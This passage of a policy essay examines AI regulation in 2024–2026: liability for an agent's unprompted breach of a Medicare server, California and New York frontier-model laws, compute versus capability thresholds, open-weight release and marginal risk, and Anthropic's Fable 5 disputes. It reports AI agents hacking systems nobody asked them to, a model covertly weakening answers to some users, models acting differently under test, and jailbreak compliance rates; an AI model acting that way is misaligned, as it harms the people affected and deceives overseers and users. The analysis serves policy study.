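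American law has the same difficulty. The main hacking statute punishes people who access a computer "knowingly" or "intentionally". In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said that an agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company. But Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties in Australia.

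A defender of use-based regulation could answer that OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, so a civil court could hold it responsible without any special law on models. That works for this case. But if a small consultancy had rented the same agent and given it the same innocent task, a court following Andreessen Horowitz's presumption would look first to the consultancy, which had no way to see how OpenAI had trained the agent. The consultancy might win by arguing that it never prompted a break-in, but the court would then need a standard for judging whether the developer had taken enough care, and the distinction between use and development doesn't provide one.

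The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to consider such a standard. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct that its company did not take reasonable steps to stop. The offence would apply only after harm, as use-based regulation does, but courts would also have to examine how the company built, tested and contained the model. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Acting only after harm depends on somebody reporting it, and OpenAI, which had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, did not email the agency until 10 September.

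### California's SB 1047

California had nearly imposed duties on developers two years earlier. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that it also applied to anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying such a model.

The bill's two main limits were on the number of operations used in training and on their cost. A leading AI chip of 2024 performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the limit of 10^26 operations took about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, a developer can pass the limit on operations while staying under the limit on cost, and the bill would not have applied to that developer.

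The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required the developer to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began. The developer also had to commission yearly audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's summary, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harms", which included cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage and mass casualties from weapons.

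Ng concentrated on that last provision, which he read as making a developer liable if a stranger used its model to cause harm on that scale. He predicted that it would stifle developers, especially those who give their models away. This was a fair worry about the mid-2024 draft. In August the legislature softened the duty to one of reasonable care, so a developer that had taken proper precautions would have had a defence even after a disaster. The amended bill still left developers unsure how much care a court would find reasonable.

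Wiener's simpler answer to the complaint about small firms was that the spending limits would exempt most smaller start-ups, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The shutdown duty would have applied only to models a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it would not have required anyone to recall published copies. Even an exempt start-up could have lost out if it depended on a larger company's free model and that company stopped releasing it.

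Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This objection is close to Ng's distinction. But Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. If so, the bill regulated too few models, which is hardly an argument for regulating none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on its use against the users, "let alone on the systems themselves". The Medicare agent is a small example, since no user had told it to hack anything.

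### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 limit and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. Every developer above the computing limit must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the largest developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

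Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban, which was the part of the act most like a red line.

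Both laws regulate developers, but mostly by requiring disclosure. Neither sets a capability level at which a company must stop, so companies still write their own thresholds. The definitions are also narrow. For example, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent reading files on a foreign health server would probably not qualify on that ground.

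The exemption for small firms may be too generous. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales could afford to train a model above the computing limit but would not have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a firm can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to whether it can build a dangerous model.

### Counting operations

California's computing limit is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and some well-known models fall between them. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND,

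$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This puts Llama 3.1 at almost four times the European threshold and well under half of California's. The same sum for three other open-weight models shows why many researchers distrust such limits:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
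| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, pointed out that the small Llama outperforms Falcon, although Falcon took about five times as much computation to train. She argued that ability also depends on the quality of the data, on training after the main run, and on techniques such as letting a model use tools or reason in steps, and that a count of training operations misses much of this. She concluded that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed limits will probably fail. She recommended limits that are adjusted as the field changes, combined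 with other measures of risk.

Her argument gained support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into a reasoning model, R1, that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Training V3 had taken about a third of the computation that triggers the European presumption. The philosopher Toby Ord added, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation each time it answers, which limits on training computation do not count.

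Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, accept that computation is a crude proxy but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it easily. They think crossing the limit should lead to closer scrutiny, and the results should decide which precautions a developer must take. A crude measure is good enough for this limited purpose if regulators can correct it, as the European Commission can.

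Hooker's argument counts against compute thresholds, although critics sometimes treat it as a case against thresholds in general. To show that a small model beats a large one, she had to compare their results on tests of ability, which are what a capability threshold uses. If DeepSeek's model can do something dangerous, a capability threshold applies to it however little compute went into its training. If anything, the failure of compute as a proxy is a reason to measure capability directly.

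Capability thresholds also have weaknesses. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one, since a better prompt or a new tool may bring the ability out later. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Regulators cannot test every model, so they need a simple way to choose which ones to examine, and the amount of computation used in training could still serve that purpose. An opponent of capability thresholds has to argue that these problems are too severe to manage, which Hooker's evidence about operation counts does not show.

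### The firm's federal roadmap

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has since moved some way towards supporting the testing of models. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but its national security proposals include, as "one option", a federal office to identify, test and benchmark dangerous abilities. The firm's examples are helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and evading human control.

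This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety belongs only to applications. An office can test whether a model can help with nerve agents before anyone has used it, and the result is a fact about the model. A model could evade human control without any user wanting it to, so evasion isn't a use of the model. The firm also proposes that developers of base models disclose basic facts such as who built the model, its intended uses and the languages it supports, with an exemption for "less powerful" models. To apply that exemption, someone has to decide how powerful a model is, which requires a threshold.

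The departure is smaller in practice than in principle, because the firm's disclosure list does not include the results of safety tests. The roadmap also does not require developers to submit models for testing, and no finding would automatically delay a release. The firm also argues that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in hacking because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. That doesn't follow, since AI could strengthen attackers more than defenders.

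The roadmap also assigns the regulation of model development to Congress and leaves states to police harmful use, which would put state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act in doubt. There are good reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty, particularly for a small company. But if Congress preempted state laws on model development and enacted only what the firm proposes, developers would have fewer duties than they have in California today. The firm writes that government should manage dangerous abilities "based on evidence, not headlines", but it does not specify what the testing office could do if the evidence showed that a model was too dangerous to release.

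## Open models and the concentration of control

A finding that a model is too dangerous to release restricts developers who publish their weights most, because they cannot offer the same model behind filters instead. LeCun thinks limits on publishing models are more dangerous than the models themselves.

### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun made his case in a June 2026 keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said people now take their questions to AI assistants instead of libraries or primary sources, and he expects them to carry assistants everywhere in devices like smart glasses. He argued that no AI system is free of bias, so if a few companies in the United States and China supply all the assistants, their biases will shape what most of the world learns. He considers this very dangerous for culture, minority languages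 and democracy, and he thinks people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, so he wants a shared open one that anybody can adapt.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. An example from Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped devise the training method behind today's language models, gives some support to the claim that open models lead to variety. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) described how responses from the Chinese open model Qwen 2 called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. After another team retrained it, using about 0.03% of the original training time, its responses described the detention of an estimated one million or more Uyghurs. Outsiders would not have been free to retrain a closed model in this way. But the example also shows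 that an open model initially reflects its maker's opinions, and most users will never retrain one. China currently dominates open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so relying on them might replace one set of biases with another.

Variety also doesn't obviously require open models at the frontier. A country that wants an assistant fluent in its languages and laws doesn't need one that can break into a hospital's computers. LeCun answers that people will use the best system available, so keeping open models well behind the frontier would leave the big companies in charge. His argument is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict only dangerous abilities, because general-purpose training tends to improve useful and dangerous abilities together.

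LeCun called limiting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison works well for control of opinion, since a government that decides which models may circulate has power over what people read. It works badly for models that act, because a person has to carry out the instructions in a printed guide to burglary, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out the break-in themselves. LeCun thinks such dangers are greatly overstated, so the strength of his analogy depends on how speculative they are, which is disputed.

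His proposed alternative is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train a model together without handing over their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters. In the standard version of this technique, called federated averaging, a coordinator then combines the copies:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

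Here w_k stands for participant k's parameters, n_k for the amount of data it trained on, and n for the total. Everyone starts the next round from the combined model. With these weights, a language community that supplies 1% of the data has 1% of the influence, so the shared model would lean towards the largest contributors unless the organisers chose different weights. Participants could partly correct this by retraining their own copies afterwards.

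Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported the general idea. LeCun expects open AI platforms to win, just as open-source software displaced Sun Microsystems' proprietary web servers. But a volunteer could contribute to that software from an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of hardware. Tapestry was still recruiting partners in June.

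### Release and deployment

Howard distinguishes releasing a model (giving other people its weights and code) from deploying it (running a system that uses them). OpenAI and Anthropic mostly deploy models without releasing them, so a rule about release mainly affects their open competitors. Anyone can cheaply retrain a released model, so Howard concluded that developers required to prove a model safe before release would have to vouch for every later version, which nobody can do. The requirement would therefore amount to a ban on open release.

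He wanted lawmakers to regulate deployed systems instead, since those can include filters and human oversight. He was criticizing California's SB 1047, though he later added that its original definitions had been meant for systems and that a drafting error had caused the problem.

Howard is right that nobody can give such a guarantee, but a law can require reasonable care instead. A rule on deployment also restrains only those who obey it. Howard grants that others could strip the safeguards from open software, and that a rule on deployment can only define what is illegal.

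The main objection to open release is that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can neither monitor how people use the model nor take it back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to Congress in 2023. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes him as saying "It's entirely out of your hands". Supporters of open models accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed letter, states that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

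A company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but a company that publishes it cannot withdraw it if a tester then finds something alarming. This is a good reason to test capable models thoroughly before release. It doesn't make every release a mistake, because most abilities are harmless and permanence also has advantages. For example, a hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides.

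### What an open model adds

An open model that cannot be recalled may still add little risk if people could already do the same harm with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a way to assess this added, or marginal, risk. An assessor identifies a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without the new model and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend themselves against any added danger, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

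OpenAI did much of this before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues studied two threats, biological weapons and hacking. They assumed that an attacker would retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models already available for download, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than the other open models, but it did not substantially extend what open models could already do.

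OpenAI tested an open model against a capability threshold, accounted for later tampering, and published the weights, which shows that testing before release need not amount to a ban. The assessment is limited because the company was judging its own product and test scores are only a proxy for real harm.

The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it looks, because o3 sits behind safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, showed how much safeguards can matter in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When its testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models used for comparison. Suppose that a closed model is able to do 60 of 100 harmful tasks and an open one 50, and that they comply at those rates:

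$$60 \times 0.08 = 4.8 \qquad\qquad 50 \times 0.94 = 47$$

An attacker gets almost ten times as much from the weaker model. The figures of 60 and 50 are invented, and a persistent attacker would narrow the gap by trying the closed model more than once. Still, the fair baseline for an open release is what attackers can already download, plus what they can get from closed models despite the safeguards.

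Against that baseline, most of the danger comes from releases that advance the open frontier. The first downloadable model with a dangerous ability changes what unsupervised people can do much more than the tenth does. While open models trail closed ones by many months, defenders can use the closed ones to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). As the gap closes, defenders lose that head start, and developers of open models can no longer say that their releases only repeat what is already available.

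Small margins also add up. If each of ten successive releases increases a dangerous ability by 10%, every assessor can truthfully report a small change, but the total increase is

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times the original level. An assessor can avoid this by comparing a model with what was available at a fixed earlier date as well as with last month's releases.

### The charge of regulatory capture

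Ng, LeCun and Andreessen all suspect that calls for such testing serve the companies that make them. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng wrote that some companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating AI's risks, giving legislators a pretext to restrict it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists supported Prohibition out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere AI safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope regulation will shield them from competition.

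The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year to follow. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half. Established firms can therefore gain from a rule that costs them money, as long as it costs their rivals a larger share of revenue.

It is harder to show that leading AI companies sought such rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which would be strange if they were trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic was the exception, concluding after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Defenders of the capture theory can reply that big companies oppose rules they dislike and still want others. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 that an agency license the most capable models. The charge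 of capture is stronger against that kind of licensing than against SB 1047, which exempted most small developers.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether the warnings are true. A drug company profits when doctors diagnose more high blood pressure, but high blood pressure still kills people. An interest is a reason to check a claim against other evidence, especially evidence from people who would rather it were false. Amodei's company sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones, but Nvidia and its co-signatories, who have the opposite interest, agree that released weights can't be recalled. The same reasoning applies to the critics. Andreessen, through his investments, and Ng, through his start-ups, would benefit from light regulation, but they may still be right that a badly designed rule would entrench large companies.

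### Private and government control in 2026

In 2026 a company and a government restricted access to a leading model within days of each other. The Trump administration had been considering a licensing regime for the most powerful models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that technology billionaires had used their influence against regulation by talking the president out of an earlier draft order.

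On 2 June, President Trump signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It said his administration would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release, and stated that its frontier-model provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing. The think tank CSIS titled its analysis *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

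Andreessen has satirized AI regulation. Coinlive describes a long post on X in which he gave exaggerated versions of the arguments on both sides and joked that AI regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. The post is weak evidence of what he thought of the order itself.

A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it had built to give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI without telling the user. The company disclosed this in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Howard objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that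 AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them.

Anthropic's policy is the best evidence for the critics' suspicion, because it handicapped potential competitors in the name of safety. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up less careful developers. Even if that was sincere, the secrecy was hard to justify, because researchers could not tell whether a weak answer had been sabotaged.

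The government went much further on 12 June, when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An official told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

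Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Open-model developers use the same kind of marginal-risk argument against Anthropic. The company added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

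*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Critics said the company had brought the ban on itself by talking about danger. A Financial Times analysis, republished in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. If Anthropic issued the warnings to handicap rivals, they backfired badly, but this does not prove that they were sincere.

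Ng saw both episodes as demonstrations of power. He accepted Fable 5's restrictions on hacking and biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's limits on AI research hindered competitors and the export controls were unjustified. He compared the research limits to Microsoft forbidding customers from using its tools to write competing software. He also predicted that other countries would invest more in open alternatives after seeing how quickly they could lose access.

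The June events support his and LeCun's worry about dependence. A company could secretly weaken a product for selected users, and an official's letter could lead to a worldwide shutdown the same evening. Nobody could have done either to people running a downloaded model on their own machines. But a light-touch policy did not prevent the shutdown. Ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, his government used existing powers to require a licence. Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime it would not admit to. A published threshold, with stated evidence and a right of appeal, would have protected Anthropic's customers better than having none did. It would also have given officials a permanent tool they could misuse, which is a fair reason for the critics to hesitate.

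Kimi K3 moved the dispute to open models in July. After reports that officials might ban Chinese open models, Nvidia published an open letter on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The signatories argued that open models spread AI's benefits, free customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

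Anthropic did not sign, but on 27 July it published a reply by Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, act against companies that copy American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

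Amodei and the signatories mainly disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories said defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more, particularly in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn common materials into a pandemic virus while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. Software defenders can often release a fix in days, so the signatories' case is stronger for hacking than for disease. Neither side can show whether attackers or defenders gain more in general, which favours Amodei's proposal to test each model. But the tests would prevent some open releases, and his chip policy would weaken Chinese competitors whatever its purpose.

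LeCun was unpersuaded and, according to Faisal, wrote on X in November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, that Amodei had always exaggerated the risks to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. The accusation misstates what Anthropic has asked for, since an open model that passed the tests could still be published. It would be closer to the truth for a model that failed, because a closed developer could keep selling a version with safeguards while an open developer might have nothing to sell.

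On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. The senators mainly asked how Nvidia's chips had reached China, and the chairman, Tim Scott, said the AI race was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang nevertheless made open models one of his three principles for American leadership, calling them important to the country's "freedom to innovate" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Another principle was that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Nvidia profits when more people run their own models, and Huang accepted that the government decides who may buy the hardware. Open release reduces developers' control more than states' control, because anyone can copy published weights but the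 largest models still need chips that a government can withhold.
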